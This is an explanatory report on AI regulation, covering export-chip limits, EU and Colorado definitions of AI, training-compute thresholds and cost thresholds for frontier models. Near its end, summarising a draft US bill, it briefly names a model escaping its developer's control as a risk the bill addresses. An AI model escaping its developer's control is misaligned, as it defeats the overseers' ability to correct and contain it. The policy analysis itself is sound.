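Firms designed products around the limits in both periods, but this did not always defeat the limits' purpose. The A800 had a third less link speed than the A100 but the same processing power, so China got most of what BIS had meant to withhold. The RTX 4090 D had 11% less TPP than the RTX 4090. The H20 had about 85% less than the H100, a real loss to anyone training a large model, even though Nvidia had designed it to come as close to the limits as it could without exceeding them.

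## AI laws that moved from systems to decisions

An exporter can calculate whether a chip exceeds BIS's limits, but no measurement shows whether a program is artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union and Colorado both defined AI in ways that could cover much ordinary software, then relied on how people use the software to keep most of it free of duties. In 2026 Colorado stopped defining AI for this purpose and regulated decisions instead.

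### Two ways to define artificial intelligence

A legislature can define AI by listing techniques or by describing what AI systems do. A list soon includes ordinary statistics, because the two fields share methods. For example, fitting a straight line through past sales to predict next month's is a simple form of machine learning that office workers have done in spreadsheets for decades. A description such as "software that makes predictions or recommendations" covers software regardless of technique, including tax calculators and route planners.

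The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI as software that produced content, predictions, recommendations or decisions and was developed with any technique listed in an annex. The annex included machine learning and systems that reason from stored knowledge, but also "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". On a literal reading, a program that ranked students by a weighted average of their marks was AI. The Commission would have had the power to add new techniques to the annex, but critics objected to the old ones it already included.

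The final AI Act of 2024 has no such list. Under its Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based, works with some autonomy, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. All software runs on machines, the ability to learn after release is optional, and a system has enough autonomy if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. The definition therefore relies on inference to distinguish AI from other software. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble adds that the definition should not cover systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons".

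### What the Commission's guidelines exclude

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. The Commission approved draft guidelines four days later and adopted the final text in July. The guidelines list four kinds of system that fall outside the definition even though some can infer "in a narrow manner".

| Kind of system | Example | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up a physics-based weather simulation | It makes established calculations faster and does not go beyond basic data processing |
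| Basic data processing | A database query, an ordinary spreadsheet, a sales dashboard | It follows fixed instructions and does not learn, reason or model |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by a preset formula | It applies set rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule performs as well |

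These exclusions remove much of what the 2021 annex covered, but the reasoning is uneven. The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques, then excludes a chess program that works by searching. It treats early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply rules supplied by doctors, as AI, but later mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. It also suggests that long use is a sign that a system does only basic data processing. Age is a poor guide to whether a method is harmless, since lenders have used statistical scoring for decades and can still refuse someone a loan unfairly.

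The Act's risk categories make these inconsistencies matter less. The Act bans a few practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, and requires transparency from some others. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements at all. For example, a spam filter that learned from labelled emails is an AI system, but its maker owes nothing for that reason. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use, and the listed uses include hiring, school admissions and scoring people's credit. (The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models depend partly on training compute.)

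Under this structure, an exclusion from the definition matters mainly where the Act would otherwise impose duties, which is also where a mistake could leave people unprotected. Excluding the weather simulation has almost no effect, because weather forecasting is not a high-risk use. Credit scoring is harder. In describing the first exclusion, the guidelines mention logistic regression, a standard credit-scoring method, as an established method, so a bank could argue that its scoring formula is not AI. The better reading is that the Commission meant to exclude only tools that speed up such calculations. The guidelines treat a fraud detector that learned from labelled transactions as AI, and a formula that learned from past borrowers' defaults is much the same. But only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

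### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) also combined a broad definition with duties that mostly depended on how a system was used. Its definition of an AI system nearly matched the European one but left out the reference to autonomy. Most duties applied only to a "high-risk" system, one that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected a person's access to education, work, financial services, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or what the person paid for them.

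The legislators defined "substantial factor" more broadly than the phrase suggests. An AI output qualified if it assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". If a manager read an AI summary of a job application along with the application itself, the summary could meet that test even if it didn't change the decision.

The act listed 18 excluded technologies, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets, but an exclusion did not apply if the tool made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A system that did neither was not high-risk anyway, so the list removed nothing from the act. It may even have caused worry, as the list of permitted uses in the Texas drone law did, because readers could infer that legislators thought a calculator might be AI. A separate exemption for systems that performed "a narrow procedural task"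 did reduce the act's coverage.

The companies that make such systems (developers) and the organisations that use them (deployers) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact caused by using AI. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, warn people before a decision, and give reasons for an unfavourable one. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these duties if they met further conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

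### Delay, a lawsuit and a replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect on 1 February 2026, the National Law Review reported. That December BSA (2024), a trade association of software companies, sent legislators a redraft that tied the definition to a system's intended purpose. This would have helped the maker of a general chatbot that an employer chose to use for hiring, and also a company that sold hiring software but described it as something else.

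Colorado legislators failed to agree on a revision of the state's AI act in their 2025 session, and in a special session that August they moved its start date to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the discrimination provisions would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred viewpoints. The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side two weeks later. This was the federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law under an executive order President Trump issued in December 2025.

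Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to suspend enforcement of the act, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on 27 April. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Weiser as already sceptical of the act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* explains that the order protects companies from penalties for anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. The judge did not consider whether the act was constitutional. MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons, which were that nobody opposed the pause and it would save the parties money.

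The legislature took up a replacement on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. The 2024 act never took effect.

### The two laws compared

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals and replaces the 2024 text. The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" used to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

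| Clause | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Thing covered | A system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | Any technology that processes personal data and computes an output to make, guide or assist a decision about a person |
| Link to the decision | Assists in making it and could alter the outcome | Is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Areas of life | Eight | Seven, without legal services; work only as an employee |
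| Calculators, databases and similar tools | Excluded unless a substantial factor | Excluded outright; spreadsheets on conditions |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Documents from developer to deployer | Required | Kept, with less detail |
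| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person, where possible | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable outcome | Principal reasons, with the type and source of data | Plain description within 30 days, more on request |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Kept |
| Review by a human | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
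| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The new act covers more kinds of technology than the 2024 act. The 2024 act required that a system make inferences, while the new one requires only that it compute, so a company can no longer avoid the law by arguing that its software is too simple to be AI. The legislature now bases the law's scope on how a technology is used rather than how it works, so new techniques will not make the definition out of date.

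An output must now affect the outcome of a decision, whereas before it only had to be capable of changing it. Ranking, scoring and recommending count as affecting the outcome, but "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not. The legislature also excluded tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, translate or draft, along with advertising, search, routine scheduling and fraud prevention.

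Two changes favour companies but have little to do with the law's scope. The attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. This protection lasts until 2030. A developer must provide documents only if it marketed, configured or sold its product for consequential decisions, which is part of what BSA had wanted. The law still covers a deployer that uses a general product for such decisions.

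### Three tools under both laws

Suppose an employer with 80 staff receives 300 applications for one job. A program trained on past hires ranks them, and the recruiter reads the top 20. Both laws cover the program because its ranking determines which applications the recruiter reads. The 2024 act would have required the employer to assess the program every year and guard against discrimination. The 2026 act requires it to post a notice and send each of the 299 rejected applicants an explanation within 30 days. Those applicants may ask for a human to reconsider, but the employer can argue that reviewing all 299 applications is not commercially reasonable.

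A lender's spreadsheet might divide an applicant's monthly debt payments by monthly income and show "decline" when the result is above 43%. An applicant who earns $5,000 and owes $2,300 a month would be declined at 46%. Colorado's 2024 act probably did not cover this formula, because it only does a calculation that a person entered and makes no inference. The European recital would exclude it for the same reason, but Colorado's act had no such recital. The act's spreadsheet exclusion would not have helped the lender, because the result was a substantial factor in the lending decision.

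The 2026 act excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models. The exclusion applies if a loan officer weighs the 46% together with the rest of the file, but not if the lender's website sends the refusal automatically. The act then covers a formula that few people would call AI, which is sensible because the applicant loses the loan whether or not the formula is AI. The lender might still claim the exclusion for "calculators", which does not require human analysis. A court would probably reject that argument because it would defeat the purpose of the act, but the drafters could have applied the same condition to both exclusions.

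Neither law covers a landlord who decides to reject a rental applicant and then asks a chatbot to write the letter, because the chatbot had no part in the decision. That changes if the landlord first asks the chatbot whether the applicant looks reliable and relies on the answer.

| Tool | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks résumés | Covered | Covered |
| Lending formula that an officer weighs with other evidence | Probably outside | Outside |
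| Lending formula that refuses people automatically | Probably outside | Covered, unless it counts as a calculator |
| Chatbot that drafts a letter after the decision | Outside | Outside |
| Chatbot whose advice the landlord relies on | Covered | Covered |

The 2026 act excludes a chatbot if nobody intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit using it for them. A landlord who relies on a chatbot's advice to screen tenants intends that use, so the exclusion does not apply to the landlord. The maker still does not have to provide documents if it never offered the chatbot for screening tenants.

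### The correction and the retreat

The 2026 act is partly a political defeat, but it also repairs the law's treatment of clerical software. Before anyone complained, the sponsors of the 2024 act had written an exemption for narrow procedural tasks and a list of office tools, which show that they did not want to regulate spell-checkers. But the act's loose definition of a substantial factor left it unclear whether it covered some clerical uses, such as summarizing an application for a manager to read. This coverage was probably unintended, and the new exclusions mostly remove it. Five of the nine legislators named on the 2024 act also put their names to its replacement.

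The duty to prevent discrimination was the main purpose of the 2024 act, so removing it was not the correction of a drafting error. The legislature gave it up after two years of industry opposition, with a lawsuit pending and the federal government opposed. The title of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) fits the change in the law's scope, but not the change in its duties.

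Colorado's existing law against discrimination still applies to decisions that software influences. The new act divides the fault between developer and deployer, and it voids contract terms that shift liability for one company's discrimination to the other. However, it no longer requires companies to look for discrimination in advance. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot tell, even from the explanation the act requires, whether a program scores a whole group lower. An employer that checks its results every year has a chance of noticing.

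### The attorney general's rules

The act requires Attorney General Weiser to adopt rules on explanations and on people's rights by 1 January 2027. It also lets the attorney general update the meaning of "materially influence", the most important phrase in the law, including by creating presumptions. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a first draft on 11 August 2026 and a hearing on 26 October.

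The August draft offered two versions of the test and asked the public to choose. The law firm Seyfarth explains that both versions presume material influence in certain cases, such as when the output limits the options available, and that a company can rebut the presumption by showing that a human judged independently. The privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) notes that one relevant factor is whether that person had the authority to reach a different decision, and that the second version would be easier for companies to satisfy. The choice between them could matter more than any exclusion in the statute. If a loan officer sees a score, reads the whole file and then agrees with the score, the score might or might not count as a material influence.

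Industry groups wanted a higher threshold for coverage. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, contrasted Colorado's test with California's new privacy rules, which apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a California business avoids those rules if a person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reviews every application alongside the ranking could therefore take the program outside California's rules, while Colorado's law could still apply if the ranking changed who got the job. California's test is clearer, but it depends on how carefully the person works, which outsiders can rarely check. Colorado's law can cover careful recruiters who don't need regulating, but it is harder to avoid by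 having a person approve whatever the program suggests.

Weiser's office issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed some changes but still thought the presumption went beyond the statute. It also asked for at least 12 months to comply after the rules become final. Weiser's office offered only a non-binding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups, including EPIC, a privacy organisation, pressed for stronger rules at the same hearing.

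As far as published reports show, the court has not ruled on whether either law is constitutional. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described the lawsuit as pending in early October, with enforcement still suspended. Weiser's promise to the court, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, also covers any replacement law but lasts only until the rulemaking ends. The new act could therefore become enforceable soon after it takes effect, unless the court steps in. To stop the act, xAI would need new arguments, because the discrimination duties it challenged in April have been removed.

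## Training-compute thresholds

Colorado can regulate decisions because an employer knows when it is choosing between applicants. The maker of a general-purpose AI model can't know everything people will do with it, since one customer may use it to write code and another to answer medical questions. The European Union and, for a time, the United States based their rules for the largest of these models on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Dozens of models have since passed the European threshold, while some very capable models have stayed below it.

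### How to estimate training compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments find compute easier to regulate than data or algorithms: large training runs are hard to hide because they need a lot of equipment and electricity, governments can restrict sales of the advanced chips, and anyone can count operations. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms without the law having to name them.

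For a standard language model, the estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that the United States used. Meta's Llama 3.1 is similar in size, with 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts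 only those parameters.

Companies often keep secret how much compute they used to train a model. Epoch AI then estimates it from the number of chips and the length of the training run or, if those are unknown, from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI checked the test-score method against models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This method puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵, so the true figure could easily be below the EU threshold. Developers know their own figures, but Ansari points out that no government can independently check what they report.

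### The American and European thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Companies that trained or planned to train a model above it had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also covered owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, fast enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ in under 12 days. The Commerce Department could replace these numbers.

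President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10²⁶ is xAI's Grok-3, released a month later. So no model known to exceed the American threshold was on the market while the order was in force, although the reporting duty could have applied to xAI while it was training the model.

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower and attaches heavier duties to it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that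 since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. According to DLA Piper, a model normally qualifies if its training took at least 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A draft had used 10²². A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations, so it just meets the compute threshold. The output condition excludes a weather model of the same size. However, a smaller model that can do many different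 tasks may still count, and a larger one with a narrow purpose may not.

| Operations | Rule | What follows for a model above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Commission guidelines, 2025 | Probably a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation, copyright and a summary of training data |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce risks and report incidents |
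| 10²⁶ | Executive Order 14110, revoked | Reports to the US government |

A provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. DLA Piper explains that the provider must show from the model's capabilities that it does not pose such a risk, and that showing that safeguards control the risk is not enough. The model is compared with the most advanced models, so the case should become easier to make as it falls behind its rivals. But it is hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the Commission has wide discretion, and providers must argue separately for each model.

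### Companies that modify a model

Many European companies adapt existing large models to their own work instead of training new ones. Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. A bank that trains the model further on 50 billion tokens of its own documents uses 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or a third of 1% of the original model's training compute. That is above the 10²³ threshold for a general-purpose model, so without the one-third test the bank might have looked like the provider of a new one.

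A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that the test applies only to companies other than the original provider, whose later versions count as the same model. A company that meets the test has duties only for its modification.

The test leaves out many harmless adaptations, but a small modification can be dangerous. DLA Piper has seen institutions use far less than a third of a model's original compute to greatly change what it can do. The guidelines describe the one-third figure as an indication, so the Commission could still treat a company that made such a change as a provider, though the company would have little reason to expect it.

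### How many models exceed the thresholds

When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, companies had announced about four models above 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI's estimates. These were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection AI's Inflection-2. Epoch AI's latest list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot rule out. The list does not separately count variants of models already included.

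Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, and only two of these, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceed 10²⁶ operations. Many of the others were no longer among the best models by 2025. Inflection-2 was one of the largest models of 2023, based on its maker's reported figure of 10²⁵ operations. Less than two years later, Grok-3 used 46 times as many.

Researchers expect many more models to cross these thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, though the 2030 figure could range from 61 to 528, depending mainly on how much companies invest. Epoch AI's projections are probably undercounts, because they cover only notable models and count all versions trained from the same base as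 one. In May 2025, it already knew of at least 324 models above the lower European threshold of 10²³.

### What growth does to a fixed number

The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year in the period these forecasters studied. At that rate, if a government sets its threshold equal to the largest run, the largest run will be about 5 times the threshold after one year and 25 times after two. Grok-3 came 23 months after GPT-4 and is estimated to have used about 22 times the compute, which fits this rate.

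Developers also learn to do more with each operation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that better methods make compute 2.8 times more effective each year. The table combines the two rates for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations that equals the largest training run when it is set.

| Years later | Largest run | Largest run divided by the threshold | Compute that now matches an original 10²⁵ model |
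|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 1 | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 25 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 125 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The third column is a reason to raise the threshold, and the fourth is a reason to lower it. The right choice depends on which harm the law is meant to prevent. If the law is meant to catch models at the frontier, because nobody yet knows what they can do, the threshold should rise with the largest training run. If it is meant to catch models that can help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because developers may later match a model that was dangerous at 10²⁵ operations with a tenth of the compute. A fixed threshold would then miss more dangerous models each year.

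The AI Act mostly follows the first view, since it compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. By that standard, the 10²⁵ presumption becomes more over-inclusive over time. Yet Article 51(3) lists both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to change the number. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it because more companies can then reach 10²⁵.

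Cheaper hardware also weakens the claim that a compute threshold spares small developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At that price, a run of 10²⁵ operations cost around $10 million in 2024. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the same run would cost less than $3 million by 2028. A start-up could afford that, even if it could not compete with the largest companies.

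### Pressure to raise the European number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the member states then have at least three months to object, and can extend that to six. A six-month wait would be about as long as the one Congress first imposed on changes to its computer export limits in the 1990s.

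In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and took effect in July 2026, could have changed the threshold, but the consolidated text of 27 July keeps it at 10²⁵. No published report shows that the Commission has used its power to update the threshold since then.

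Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who defend the threshold approach, recommended raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, and reviewing it periodically. In mid-2025 that change would have dropped 23 of the 25 models for which Epoch AI has estimates below the threshold, including GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only months earlier. By late 2026, with larger models on the market, a threshold of 10²⁶ would be easier to defend. But if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, after about 17 months they would exceed the new threshold by as much as they had exceeded the old one. The periodic review is therefore the more important half of the recommendation.

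The Commission has some reason to wait before changing the threshold. Bertuzzi describes a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable, and a company that prepared for enforcement in August 2026 could fairly complain if the threshold changed that summer. But the Commission has few people to handle the extra models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 works out to three to nine models per staff member, many from companies arguing that their models are too weak to matter.

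### Sacks and the draft American bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would apply the same threshold, treating models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

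Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said leading models were trained with roughly 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, and argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. If 10²⁷ is right, the compute used in the largest training runs has only about doubled since Grok-3, which is much slower than fivefold growth a year. But 10²⁷ is a round figure, and developers publish too little to check it.

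Sacks is right about the distance between the threshold and the frontier. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, all of them large companies or well-funded start-ups, so the warning about most of Silicon Valley depends on costs falling. At $3 million a run, it would be much more plausible. If a statute fixed the threshold, Congress would have to act to change it.

The effect of the wide coverage also depends on what the bill does to covered models. Stanciuc reports that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A small company with a harmless model would have little to fear from this power, and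 its main burden would probably be the cost of outside evaluation. Safety advocates made the opposite criticism, that the draft would make a dangerous model too hard to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on which state laws the bill would override, but that change would not address Sacks's criticism.

### Capable models below the threshold

In March 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named eight noteworthy frontier models. Only four of them (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0, o3 and Grok-3) correspond to entries on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S do not, though some may be among the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out as exceeding that threshold.

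R1 is almost certainly below the threshold. DeepSeek built it from an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek says V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, a third of the EU threshold. GPT-4, which was two years old when R1 came out and far weaker at mathematics, used about six times as much compute.

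A scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use helps explain how a smaller model can come so close. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token, from its training compute C:

Loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The calculated loss is 1.84 at 10²⁵ operations, 1.80 at 10²⁶ and 1.77 at 10²⁷. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that models on modest budgets will approach the best ones. They are less certain about models that learn from their own attempts instead of human text, and their data on model size were inconclusive. Still, if the scaling law is roughly right, the models on either side of a compute threshold become harder to tell apart as the threshold rises.

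Developers can also make models more capable without much more training compute, mainly through distillation, reinforcement learning and extra computing when the model runs.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the 10²⁵ threshold, yet the model may inherit much of the ability of a teacher that took 3.6 × 10²⁵. In the simplest case, the EU guidelines require the developer to add the compute used to train the original model, according to DLA Piper, which brings this example to about 3.8 × 10²⁵. That is easy for a company distilling its own model, but a company that collects answers from a competitor's model does not know how much compute to add and has no incentive to find out.

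In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. A threshold on total training compute should include this work, but the formula above counts only the first stage of learning from text. Training by outside companies is a larger problem. A company could take an openly available model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and use another 10²⁴ operations to teach it to reason through hard problems. That is under 3% of the original compute, so under the one-third test the company has not made a new model, however much better the result is.

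The last method needs no further training. A model can produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations for a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ for one that does extra computing when it runs. Neither the EU Act nor the revoked American order attached any duty to that extra computing. Ansari adds that developers also build software around a model to give it tools and a lasting memory, and that some of the resulting ability lies in this software, not in the model.

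Extra computing at run time adds to the cost of every answer, so a company that serves millions of customers would often do better to train a larger model. But a person who wants one answer to one dangerous question could afford to run a small model for days. The threshold is therefore weakest against the kind of misuse that most worries its supporters.

### Compute as a first filter

People who defend compute thresholds generally accept these points and reply that compute only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. Estimating compute takes one multiplication, so it is much quicker than thorough testing, which requires skilled people. Ansari, who thinks training compute no longer determines how capable frontier models are, still calls the thresholds a useful pre-screen. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds in general as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise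 lawmakers to provide ways to change both the number and the measure.

The reply works best for a rule with mild consequences. Executive Order 14110 only asked companies above the threshold for information, so the developer of a harmless model just had some extra paperwork. The EU threshold also triggers duties that apply at once and continue unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise. Covering a model unnecessarily therefore burdens its provider much more, which makes the outdated threshold a real problem. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria other than compute. It could designate a model like R1 this way, but only after someone has noticed how capable the model is.

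A threshold could also rise without amendment as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Epoch AI expects about 11 notable models in 2030 to use at least a tenth of the compute of that year's largest training run, and 235 to have passed the fixed figure of 10²⁶. A moving threshold would be harder for developers to plan for, because a model's status would depend on what competitors were training in secret. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a figure each year, such as a tenth of the largest training run reported to it, and applying it only to training that began afterwards.

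## Thresholds on a developer's costs, revenue and spending

As computing gets cheaper, more companies pass a fixed compute threshold, including companies that legislators never meant to regulate. American legislators responded by adding financial thresholds. Some are based on the cost of training a model, so the law's scope still depends on the model. Others are based on the developer's revenue or spending, an approach called entity-based scope. Sponsors intended both kinds to exclude universities and start-ups.

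### The cost test in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, originally had no monetary threshold. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March version, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. It also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks, because Wiener expected training to become more efficient. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could not tell what the performance clause meant, and that equating size with risk made the definition both too broad and too narrow. The committee agreed that the clause was unclear and asked who would choose the benchmarks.

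Wiener later dropped that clause and added a minimum training cost. At a town hall described in Transformer's *Wiener*, he announced that a model would also have to cost at least $100 million to train. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to calculate the cost using average cloud-computing prices at the start of training.

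The two conditions roughly matched in 2024, when 10²⁵ operations cost an estimated $10 million or so and a run of 10²⁶ therefore cost about $100 million. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the same run would cost about $51 million by 2026, and only models above roughly 2 × 10²⁶ operations would meet the price condition. That condition would have worked like a compute threshold that rises by about 40% a year without a vote. The largest training runs are growing much faster than that, but the condition would have exempted a start-up that reached 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million.

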